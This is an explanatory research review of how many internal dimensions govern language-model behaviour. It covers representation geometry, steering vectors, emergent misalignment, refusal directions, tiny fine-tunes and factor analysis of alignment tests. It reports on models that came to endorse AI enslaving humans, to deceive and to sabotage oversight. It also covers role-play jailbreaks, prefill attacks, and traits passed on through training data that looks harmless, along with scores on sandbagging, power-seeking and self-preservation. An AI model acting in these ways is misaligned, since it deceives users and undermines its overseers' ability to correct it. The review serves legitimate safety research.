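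In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found a similar hump in five language models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They drew five batches of 10,000 passages, each about 20 words long, from each of three text collections. They ran Gride on the last-token vectors at a scale where the estimate was stable, typically using the 32nd and 64th neighbours. In four of the models the hump began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, an older model from Meta, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

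To find out what the model does there, Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on the vectors from each layer. As the estimate rose, the classifiers got worse at identifying how long a sentence was or which words it contained. Their accuracy at detecting two swapped words, or a word that made no sense in its sentence, was at or near its highest within the hump. The estimate stayed low in every layer when the researchers shuffled the words of the text collections, and an untrained model showed no hump. The hump seems to come from the model processing the passage's meaning, but Cheng and colleagues leave establishing a causal link to future work.

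Neither low nor high dimension estimates indicate a better model in general. In the image networks, lower estimates in the last hidden layer went with higher accuracy. In the language models, a higher peak was weakly associated with better next-word prediction (a rank correlation of −0.46 between the peak and the prediction error, with p = 0.09). An earlier start to the hump was more strongly associated with better prediction (0.65 between the starting layer and the error, with p = 0.01). Both correlations rest on only 15 combinations of model and text collection. The image and language results are compatible because they concern different layers.

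### One document at a time

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) made a separate estimate for each of 2,244 documents, using all of its first 1,024 tokens. The estimates were around ten, compared with about 40 for sets of last tokens from many texts, and again peaked in the early to middle layers. But shuffling a document raised the estimate, whereas shuffling had lowered it for Cheng and colleagues.

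Both results can be true of the same model. The tokens of a coherent document share a subject, which makes their vectors alike in many respects, and shuffling the tokens makes the vectors less alike. Thousands of unrelated passages have no common subject. Their vectors differ because of the information the model extracts from each passage, and it presumably can't extract much from shuffled words.

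Documents that a model found harder to predict also had higher estimates, in all four of the models tested. Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate the connection with a toy calculation. Suppose that the model's predictions are spread evenly over all the possible probability distributions on $D$ words. The average entropy of a prediction, which measures how uncertain it is, is then

$$\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1D,$$

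which grows roughly like $\log D$. It is 1.93 for ten words and 4.19 for a hundred. Real predictions are not spread evenly, and a general proof is still missing.

They also trained a linear classifier to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones using only the estimates from each layer of Llama 3 8B. It was 90 to 94% accurate on three data sets, compared with 53 to 80% for Llama Guard, a language model trained for this task. But in one of the data sets the harmless examples came from a general text collection, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell prompts from other documents. In another, accuracy fell to between 59 and 68% for prompts of 100 to 500 tokens, which give the estimator fewer points.

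### How vocabulary changes the estimate

The number of different words in a sample can determine which of two dimension estimates is higher. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared nouns with prepositions in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at a noun or a preposition and took the last-token vectors of 10,000 passages for each. Nouns had the higher estimate in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each type, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

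The reversal comes from which neighbours enter the calculation. Suppose that $N$ passages end in $n$ different words, each equally often, so that every word has $m = N/n$ passages. If vectors for the same word cluster together, a point's closest neighbours are the other $m-1$ passages that end in its word. With neighbours up to the $k$-th and $k$ smaller than $m$, the estimate describes how the vector for a single word changes with its context. When $k$ is at least twice $m$, both of the neighbours that Gride compares belong to other words, and the estimate describes how words differ. The changeover starts at $k = m$, or

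$$n = \frac{N}{k}.$$

For 10,000 passages and $k = 128$, that is about 78 words. The first comparison had, on average, more than 230 passages per preposition and fewer than four per noun, so it compared variation within single prepositions to variation between nouns.

They tested the formula on eleven data sets, containing between one and 10,000 nouns, at six values of $k$. The changeover in the estimates came where the formula predicted. Clustering by word was nearly complete in the early and middle layers. In the last layers, for the most varied data sets, only 20 to 40% of a point's neighbours shared its word, which is still far more than chance.

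This complicates the earlier results from Cheng and colleagues, who let their passages end on any word. If one passage in twenty ended in "the", 500 points in each batch would share that word, far more than the 64 neighbours they typically used. A rare word might occur only once. Their estimates therefore probably average the variation among passages that end in the same common word with the variation among passages that end in different rare words.

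### What a fall in local dimension can tell

Ruppik and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, pooled tokens from many texts and ran TwoNN on each token's 128 nearest neighbours to estimate the local dimension. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on 10,000 examples of dialogues about things like hotel bookings. On other dialogues from the same source, the average local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations. It hardly changed on Reddit comments and Wikipedia, with differences of 0.08 and 0.1, so measuring the model only on Wikipedia would have given little sign of the fine-tuning.

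A fall in dimension can also accompany learning. In another experiment, Ruppik and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers modulo 197 (so that 155 + 88 gives 46), using between 10% and 50% of all the possible sums. Every run soon reached almost perfect accuracy on the training sums. Only the runs trained on more than 20% of the sums learned, much later, to solve the rest, a delayed success known as grokking. In those runs, the average local dimension on the training data fell markedly at about the time accuracy on the unseen sums began to rise. The fall is therefore useful for detecting, from the training data alone, that a network has started to generalise, but it gave little advance warning.

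Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, report something similar for image networks. "Alignment" in their title means similarity between representations, not whether an AI system behaves as people intend. They measured it by fitting a linear regression from one network's vectors to another's on some photographs and testing it on others. They did the same with brain scans of people who had looked at the same photographs. Networks with a lower local dimension classified images better, and their representations were more similar to those of the best network and to the scans. The link weakened as the neighbourhoods used to estimate dimension grew.

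Larger image networks had a lower local dimension, with a correlation of −0.76 between the estimate and the logarithm of the number of parameters. But when Cheng and colleagues compared three sizes of the language model Pythia, from 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, the peak dimension rose with size. Yu and colleagues tested no language models, and they say the reason for the link with generalisation remains unclear. Their result is no reason to expect larger language models to have simpler representations or to behave better.

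### The true dimension cannot rise

Most of this work takes the estimates as at least a rough guide to the dimension of the representations. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that they are not even that. Their argument starts from a property of network layers. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that

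$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

for all $x$ and $y$, which means that it never makes two points more than $L$ times as far apart as they were. Multiplying by a weight matrix has this property, and so do the usual activation functions, pooling and normalisation. Attention, the operation through which tokens draw on earlier tokens, has it as long as the inputs stay within some bound. A chain of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz.

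A Lipschitz function cannot raise the pointwise dimension, which is the rate at which the probability inside a small ball shrinks with its radius. Take a ball of radius $\rho$ around an input $x$. The function sends everything in it to within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$, and so

$$P\big(\text{output within } L\rho \text{ of } f(x)\big) \;\ge\; P\big(\text{input within } \rho \text{ of } x\big).$$

If the inputs have dimension $d$ at $x$, the right-hand side shrinks like $\rho^d$. The left-hand side can't shrink any faster, and the constant $L$ makes no difference in the limit, so the outputs have dimension at most $d$ at $f(x)$. A layer can lower the dimension, as when it flattens a sheet into a line, but it can't raise it.

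Yet the estimates do rise. Schulte and Rügamer found the increase again in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages and six neighbourhood sizes. If the true dimension can't rise where the estimate does, then the estimate's ups and downs aren't reliable evidence of changes in the true dimension. People who use the estimators often assume that they are, even while granting that the values are too low. The problem remains if the data lie on several separate surfaces, because the theorem applies to each of them. In an image network, the estimates rose even within single categories.

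*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives an example that helps explain how this can happen. If you stretch one side of a sheet by a huge factor, a finite sample of points from it looks like a line, and the estimated dimension is about 1. If a later layer shrinks the long side again, the estimate rises to 2, although the sheet had two dimensions all along.

In a language model, attention mixes the tokens, so the theorem applies only to the vectors of all the tokens taken together. The last token's vector depends on other tokens' vectors in the layer below as well as its own, so the dimension of a set of last-token vectors could in principle rise as attention adds information from more of each text.

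Schulte and Rügamer have another result that closes this gap. A model's vocabulary is finite, so one could write all possible texts in a numbered list, and each text gives one particular vector at each position and layer. Suppose that some vector occurs with a probability of one in a million. Every ball around it, however small, then contains at least that much probability, and the pointwise dimension is

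$$\lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log p(r)}{\log r} = 0,$$

because the numerator never drops below $\log 10^{-6}$ while the denominator goes to minus infinity. At a radius of $10^{-60}$ the ratio is already no more than 0.1. The true dimension of a language model's representations is therefore zero in every layer.

Dimension estimates can still make sense despite this result. A sheet of paper consists of a finite number of atoms, but we can sensibly call it two-dimensional at the scale of a hand. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treats the representations as points on a smooth surface and estimates its dimension at 1 to 3% of the number of coordinates in six small models. That doesn't contradict the theorem, since separate points can lie on a smooth surface, just as the fractions lie on a line. But many different surfaces pass through the same points. Schulte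 and Rügamer add that text differs from photographs because nothing lies halfway between two words, whereas there is always another shade between two shades of grey. A dimension above zero can only describe the representations at some chosen scale.

### What the estimates follow instead

To explain why so many networks show the same hump, Schulte and Rügamer examined the distances that the estimators use. In the early layers, the last-token vectors of different passages move apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. This pushes the ratios of those distances towards 1, which raises the TwoNN and Gride estimates. For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.2, the TwoNN formula gives $1/\log 1.2$, or about 5.5. Adding 1 to both distances reduces the ratio to 1.1 and raises the result to about 10.5.

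They then looked for the cause of the growing distances. It can't be the number of coordinates, which is 4,096 in every layer of these models. The average angle between vectors hardly changes either. The vectors do get longer, in step with the distances, but enlarging everything by the same factor would leave the ratios as they were. So Schulte and Rügamer also examined how the variance is distributed over directions, using the entropy

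$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components. The entropy is high when many directions share the variance and low when a few have most of it. For variances of 8, 1 and 1, $e^S$ is about 1.9, close to the participation ratio of 1.5. In the language models the entropy rose and fell with the dimension estimates, and the match was also close in image networks. They suggest that the hump reflects the variance spreading over more linear directions and then concentrating again.

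It is plausible that TwoNN reflects only the spread of variance, but the evidence is a resemblance between curves, and an older result doesn't fit well. Ansuini and colleagues found that in VGG-16 the number of components needed for 90% of the variance changed across the layers in much the same way whether or not the network had been trained. The TwoNN estimate rose and then fell across the layers in the trained network but stayed flat in the untrained one. If TwoNN reflected only the spread of variance, the two measures should have behaved alike. Entropy isn't the same as a 90% count, however, so it would be worth calculating entropy for untrained networks too.

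Many of the practical findings hold whichever explanation is right. The classifier for malicious prompts and the correlation with accuracy on photographs don't depend on the estimates being true dimensions. Researchers can use the estimates as geometric statistics if they compare ones made with the same number of points, the same neighbourhood size and a similar vocabulary. But they can no longer safely read them as the number of coordinates a network uses. The 5 to 38 dimensions in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* are therefore poor evidence that 38 numbers would be enough to describe what those models compute.

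### Encoding content and having dispositions

Even a perfect estimator would not settle how much preference data oversight needs, because it would measure how a model encodes its inputs, not the model's dispositions, such as a tendency to flatter or deceive.

The dimension of a model's representations can differ greatly from the complexity of its behaviour. If the representations of all possible prompts lay along a single line, their dimension would be 1. But if that line were divided into twenty stretches, and the model could be either honest or dishonest in each, there would be about a million possible patterns of behaviour. Changes to the later layers could turn one pattern into another without moving any point on the line. Conversely, a model that refuses every request behaves very simply, however many dimensions it uses to encode the requests.

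The choice of texts also weakens the inference. Most of these studies used books, web pages and encyclopedia articles, and a model processing a Wikipedia passage has little opportunity to mislead a user or evade a supervisor. To count dispositions, researchers have to hold the inputs fixed, change the model or compare many models, and count the independent ways the behaviour changes.

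## How few internal directions or parameters control a model's character?

Researchers can change a model's dispositions without changing its prompts, by altering its representations as it writes or its weights beforehand. Adding one vector can make a polite model malicious, and adjusting only 13 numbers can raise a model's score on school mathematics from 76% to 91%. These results are good evidence that a few dimensions control a great deal of behaviour. But the models had all already learned from a vast amount of text, which affects what the results imply about the need for preference data.

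### Finding a direction and testing it

To find the direction for a trait, researchers collect two sets of answers to the same questions, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. They average the model's representations over each set and subtract:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}.$$

Suppose that representations had only three coordinates, and that they averaged (3, 1, 4) for rude answers and (1, 1, 5) for polite ones. The direction for rudeness, $v$, would then be the difference, (2, 0, −1). Subtracting removes anything the two sets share, such as the subject of the questions, but keeps every systematic difference between them. If the rude answers are also shorter, $v$ is partly a direction for brevity.

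Researchers test the vector by steering, which means adding it back while the model answers new questions. Each representation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the answers get ruder as $\alpha$ rises, and a random vector of the same length has no such effect, then the direction influences rudeness rather than just correlating with it.

The subtraction yields one vector per trait, regardless of how the model produces it. If a model had five separate mechanisms for flattery, the method would blend them into one vector, and adding that vector might well produce flattery. Successful steering therefore shows that one direction is enough to produce a trait, but not that the trait has only one direction.

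### A map of 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for whole characters and asked how many dimensions these vectors span. They used a language model to help list 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, and wrote five instructions for each. They put the same 240 questions to the model being studied under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged whether each answer fully played the role or still sounded like an AI with some of the role's qualities. They averaged the representations separately for each kind of answer, so one role could yield two vectors. They repeated the procedure with 240 character traits, using pairs of opposite instructions, and ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors and another on the trait vectors.

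| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance, roles | Components for 70% of the variance, traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 377 | 19 | 7 |

The first component of the role vectors is nearly the same in all three models, and the roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 between any two of them. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The models' ordinary assistant character is near the first end, beside the consultants. By the third component, the correlation between Qwen and Llama has fallen to 0.56, and Gemma's component is almost unrelated to either.

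Lu and colleagues then defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average representation of the ordinary assistant minus the average of all the roles. It closely matches the first component. When they steered Qwen a little away from the assistant end and told it to be an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When they steered further, the models tended to write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made the models safer. Without steering, prompts that told a model to play a character who would help with something harmful succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. In Qwen and Llama, the researchers cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% by stopping the representation from falling below a set point on the axis, without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability.

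Position on the axis leaves out much of a model's character. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but a model gives harmful answers more often when playing the demon. Across many roles, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

The counts in the table also depend on the list of roles, which Lu and colleagues call "likely incomplete". Once their mean is subtracted, 463 vectors can span at most 462 dimensions, so the study could not have found a thousand even if they existed. The 70% threshold leaves out almost a third of the variance. Averaging 1,200 answers into one vector also removes differences in how a character behaves across situations. For example, if a character is honest except when someone threatens to shut it down, its vector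 will match that of a consistently honest character unless the 240 questions bring up shutdown.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is the most striking evidence that a few directions matter for safety. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes and no warning about them. When asked questions unrelated to code, such as what to do about boredom, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% with the later GPT-4.1.

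The 20% applies to eight questions that the researchers had selected. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate was 6% on a wider set of 48, which the researchers had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, and the same code had no comparable effect. The model seems to have generalised the malice that the examples implied, rather than the habit of writing bad code.

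Later researchers looked for what the damaged models have in common. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and found broad misalignment each time. They analysed the models with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, here 2.1 million. They picked the thousand directions, or features, that had become most active after the bad training, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.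 *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar control in four open models, where steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

Nadaf looked for the structure before any bad training, in one model, Qwen2.5-14B. He compared the model's representations of identical text when the instructions described the speaker as reckless and as careful. From these differences he kept four directions for each of four subjects, in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The sets for different subjects overlapped at 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0.0008. When he blocked the shared directions throughout a course of bad training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model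 produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in the training examples, so blocking may have prevented the model from learning the behaviour at all, rather than only stopping it from spreading.

Models trained on different data also share some internal components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parallel attention units in each layer, by how far each one pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, the expected number of shared heads would be $368 \times (5/368)^3$, or about 0.001. Restoring the original output of each copy's top five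 heads cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, from 51% to 13% in the financial copy and from 42% to 11% in the sports copy. The medical copy therefore kept more than half of its misalignment. The overlap is also less surprising because all three copies started from the same model.

Even so, the results do not fit a single line from good to evil. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models did so without being broadly malicious, while the insecure-code models were malicious unprompted but usually still refused explicit harmful requests. If both behaviours increased with one underlying quantity, the model with more of it would be worse in both respects. Wang and colleagues found a third pattern in a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more inclined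 to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from one narrow training set varies across questions.

Moving a model along one of these directions can take little data. In the OpenAI experiments, training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. This is encouraging for oversight, although the developers knew what was wrong and the model had behaved well shortly before.

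### Counting the directions of refusal

The number of directions researchers find can depend heavily on their method, as work on refusal shows. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction determines whether a chat model refuses a request. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for more directions with the same effect and found cones of them, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested. Each cone consists of all non-negative combinations of several perpendicular directions, and any direction inside it controls refusal. The researchers also warn that perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms, because a change along one can affect another in later layers.

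Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted a direction for each of eleven kinds of request that models decline, including requests that are harmful, too vague to answer, or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Identical directions have a cosine of 1, and random directions in thousands of dimensions have a cosine near 0, so the eleven directions are related but distinct. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mostly affected how it refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for more information.

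One can get three different dimensions from this. Suppose every pair of directions had a cosine of exactly 0.5. The eleven vectors would be linearly independent, so they would span eleven dimensions. The matrix of their cosines has one eigenvalue of 6 and ten of 0.5, so their participation ratio, the measure of effective dimension, would be

$$\frac{11^2}{6^2 + 10 \times 0.5^2} \approx 3.1.$$

If we count only effects on the refusal rate, there is one dimension.

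We can't infer from these three numbers how many comparisons it takes to teach a model to refuse only harmful requests, which is what developers want. Steering raised refusals of harmless requests along with refusals of harmful ones, so refusing only the harmful ones depends on how the model distinguishes the two, not on its position along that one dimension. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for judging a request harmful and for refusing it. Setting the overall refusal rate may take few comparisons, but correcting mistakes about which requests are harmful requires examples of the requests that the model gets wrong.

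### How few weights need to change

The weights offer another way of counting. Suppose a model has $D$ parameters, which together form a vector $\theta_0$. Instead of training all of them, one can fix a random matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns and train only the $d$ numbers in $z$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

A model can be trained so that every parameter can change, but only along $d$ random directions in parameter space. The intrinsic dimension of the training objective is the smallest $d$ for which this restricted training reaches 90% of the performance of full training. Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced the measure in 2018, and Armen Aghajanyan, Luke Zettlemoyer and Sonal Gupta later used it to explain why fine-tuning works so well on language models.

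This dimension counts the conditions that a task imposes on the parameters. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters, and it performs a task perfectly whenever ten particular weighted sums of them have the right values. Write the conditions as $A\theta = b$, where $A$ has ten rows. Restricted training then has to solve

$$APz = b - A\theta_0,$$

which is ten equations in $d$ unknowns. For a random $P$ there is almost always a solution when $d$ is 10 or more, and almost never when it is smaller. The other 990 dimensions make no difference to the task. The count also depends on the starting point, because a model that already meets nine of the conditions may need only a small correction to come within 90%.

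In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduced TinyLoRA, a low-rank adapter with very few trainable numbers. It changes each weight matrix by adding a weighted mix of a few fixed random patterns, built from that matrix's strongest directions. Only the mixing weights are trained, and many matrices share them. The researchers trained them with reinforcement learning, which makes the model's own solutions more likely when the final answer is right. Training 13 numbers raised the score of a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training 120 raised it to 95%.

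The number of parameters needed depends on whether we measure the final score or the improvement from training. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and averaged the results of six mathematics tests. The untrained model scored 40.3%, and full training raised this to 55.2%. Training 13 parameters gave 50.1%, which is more than 90% of the fully trained score, so the dimension is at most 13 by the usual definition. But the untrained model already had 73% of that score. Thirteen parameters achieved only 66% of the improvement, 196 achieved 87% and 392 achieved 95%. Achieving 90% of the improvement would therefore take between 196 and 392 parameters.

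Such a small change can hardly contain much mathematics. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, about as much as a short phrase. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. They also found that larger models needed fewer trainable parameters to get close to the results of full training, which fits this idea. But Llama models needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen models of equal performance, so the count reflects the model's earlier training as much as the task.

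Learning by imitation was much less efficient. When the model trained on written solutions instead of its own graded attempts, it reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues' explanation is that a written solution contains many details that don't affect whether it is right, and the model has to imitate them all, whereas a grade conveys only whether the answer is right. A preference comparison is closer to a grade than to a written solution, so training on comparisons might also work through very small changes to the model. The experiment doesn't test that, however, and judgements about character are less clear-cut than the answer to a sum.

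The first experiment trained few parameters but used a lot of data. It had 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, which makes 90,000 graded answers for 208 bits of change. The researchers weren't trying to save data, and they cite other work in which a single problem, used repeatedly, improved a model's reasoning. But a computer can grade 90,000 sums at almost no cost, while having people compare 90,000 pairs of answers would cost much more.

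There is less evidence from weights about character. The research agenda from Resolution mentions two studies. Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to have particular personality traits and subtracted the original weights to get vectors they could scale and add together. Baines and colleagues (2026) trained low-rank adapters for the Big Five personality traits and used them to control other traits as well. Both studies started from traits that people had already named.

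### Low rank in what the model writes

One can also look for low-dimensional structure without opening the model, by examining only the probabilities it gives to words. Imagine a huge table with a row for every prompt $x$ and a column for every possible continuation $f$ followed by a next token $t$. The entry is

$$M_{x,(f,t)} = \log P(t \mid x, f),$$

the logarithm of the probability that the model writes $t$ after the prompt and that continuation. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others as weighted sums. If the rank were 100, a hundred prompts would be enough to work out the model's probabilities after any other prompt, once one knew the right weights.

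Part of this would be true of any language model. When no continuation comes between the prompt and the predicted token, the last layer computes next-token scores as weighted sums of the coordinates of one representation, so the rank can't be much above 4,096 in a model with 4,096 coordinates. With longer continuations, many nonlinear layers come between the prompt and the prediction, and nothing guarantees a low rank. According to Resolution, Golowich and colleagues (2025) found that the extended table still has approximately low rank.

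This may help explain a strange effect known as subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave one model a preference, had it generate training data that seemed to have nothing to do with that preference, and trained a second model on the data. The second model acquired the preference too. Low rank suggests how this could happen. Suppose that the log-probability of any text $y$ after a prompt $x$ is exactly

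$$\log P(y \mid x) = a(x) \cdot b(y),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors of $r$ numbers. Suppose also that the new preference adds the same vector $\delta$ to every $a(x)$. The log-probability of each text then changes by $\delta \cdot b(y)$, even if the text is only a list of numbers. If the second model learns to match these changes on $r$ texts whose vectors $b(y)$ are linearly independent, it has $r$ equations for the $r$ coordinates of $\delta$. Only one $\delta$ satisfies them, so the second model ends up with the preference as well.

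Real models fit this only approximately, and the second model sees samples of text instead of exact probabilities. But Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) used the low-rank structure to control subliminal learning in detail, as Africa and Irving report in the Resolution agenda. This kind of coupling could help oversight by letting comparisons in one domain substitute for comparisons in another. But it also means that a person who reads every training example may see nothing wrong with data that pass on a bad trait. A low-rank approximation that is good on average can also leave out rare behaviour, just as estimates based on variance can.

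### Does one direction make a concept simple?

The main objection to drawing conclusions about data from these small numbers comes from a discussion of *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on LessWrong. The post argues that people's values can be learned from their behaviour only if those values have few dimensions, and calculates how much data that would take. One commenter offered emergent misalignment as further evidence that values are low-dimensional, since one or a few directions seem to control a model's general sense of good and evil.

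Another commenter replied that models probably also have only one or a few directions for "elephant". That doesn't make elephants simple. A single number couldn't explain an elephant to an alien, because it is meaningful only to a system that already has a concept of elephants, and in a language model that concept is spread through the weights. Similarly, a direction for goodness shows that the model can place things on a scale of goodness it has already learned, but not how much information that scale contains or how many examples it took to learn.

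The first commenter accepted this but thought the scale couldn't be enormously complicated either, because a model with 8 billion parameters fits into about 8 gigabytes and holds a great deal of other knowledge besides some idea of goodness. The commenter also guessed that fewer than ten principal components would account for most of the variation in how people rank possible actions.

The limit of 8 gigabytes is too loose to help estimate how much preference data is needed. It comes to 64 billion bits, and each comparison supplies at most one. If the concept of goodness took up one ten-thousandth of the model, teaching it from nothing would still require at least 6.4 million comparisons. The figure of about ten components would matter more, but it is only a guess, and even if it were right, we would still need to know how each component applies to a new case.

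However, developers start with a model that has already learned a concept of goodness from text. If that concept is roughly right, comparisons only have to get the model to act on it. The 200 examples that reversed emergent misalignment suggest that this can take little data, and both commenters could agree on that. If the concept is wrong, the number of directions doesn't indicate how much data is needed to correct it. A model that had learned about elephants only from cartoons might still have a single direction for "elephant", but steering along it would produce elephants that talk. Correcting this would take examples of real elephants, and the number needed would depend on how inaccurate the cartoons were.

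## Along how many dimensions do models differ in alignment tests?

Researchers can also count dimensions without changing any model, by comparing the test results of many models. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) compared 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour and found one general factor. Taken at face value, that is far fewer than the thousand dimensions Africa and Irving hope for.

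### From a table of scores to a number of factors

The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each behaviour. Researchers standardise every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. The columns for flattery and deception correlate if the models that flatter less also deceive less. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are again the variances along the principal components, and they add up to $p$ for $p$ behaviours.

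Suppose there are three behaviours and every pair has a correlation of 0.6. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the first component accounts for 2.2/3, or 73%, of the variance. A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the component, here 0.86 for all three. Squaring the loading gives the share of that behaviour's variance that the component accounts for.

Factor analysis in the strict sense adds an assumption, namely that a few hidden factors produce all the correlations and that whatever else affects a behaviour is peculiar to it. In symbols,

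$$R = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi,$$

where $R$ is the table of correlations, $\Lambda$ holds the loadings and $\Psi$ has entries only on its diagonal. With a single factor, two behaviours with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 must have a correlation of 0.72, and the data can contradict that. Principal components make no such prediction, which is why *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls factor models testable and principal component analysis not. Petrova and Burden call their method factor analysis, but they calculated principal components.

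Either way, researchers have to decide how many factors to keep, because even random scores correlate by chance. If the scores of $n$ models on $p$ behaviours are pure noise, the largest eigenvalue is roughly $(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2$. For 37 behaviours, that is 1.4 with a thousand models but 5.0 with 24 models. Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, allows for this. It generates many random tables of the same size as the real one and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the random eigenvalues at the same rank.

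### One general factor in 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden assembled 904 scenarios, many of which put the model under pressure to behave badly. In one, a user wants help polishing the finances of a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model points this out, the user replies that WeWork lost money too, and then mentions having raised $2 million before. The model passes if it stands by its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5. On 50 conversations that people also rated, its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84.

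Of all the correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, far above the threshold of 5.34 from random data, and no other eigenvalue passed it. The first component carried 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. Loadings were positive for 36 of the 37 behaviours, but they varied a great deal:

| Behaviour | Loading on the general factor | Share of its variance accounted for |
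|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 0.963 | 93% |
| Sycophancy | 0.885 | 78% |
| Power-seeking | 0.737 | 54% |
| Prefill attacks | 0.493 | 24% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.468 | 22% |
| Sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) | 0.232 | 5% |
| Self-preservation | −0.113 | 1% |

The 40% of variance outside the first component is therefore concentrated in certain behaviours, several of which matter a good deal for oversight. Some of the low loadings may be harmless. Nearly every model scored close to 5 on sandbagging, for example, so the small differences could be noise. But noise doesn't explain the low loading for prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, because those scores ranged from 1.80 to 4.76. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, got only 3.36.

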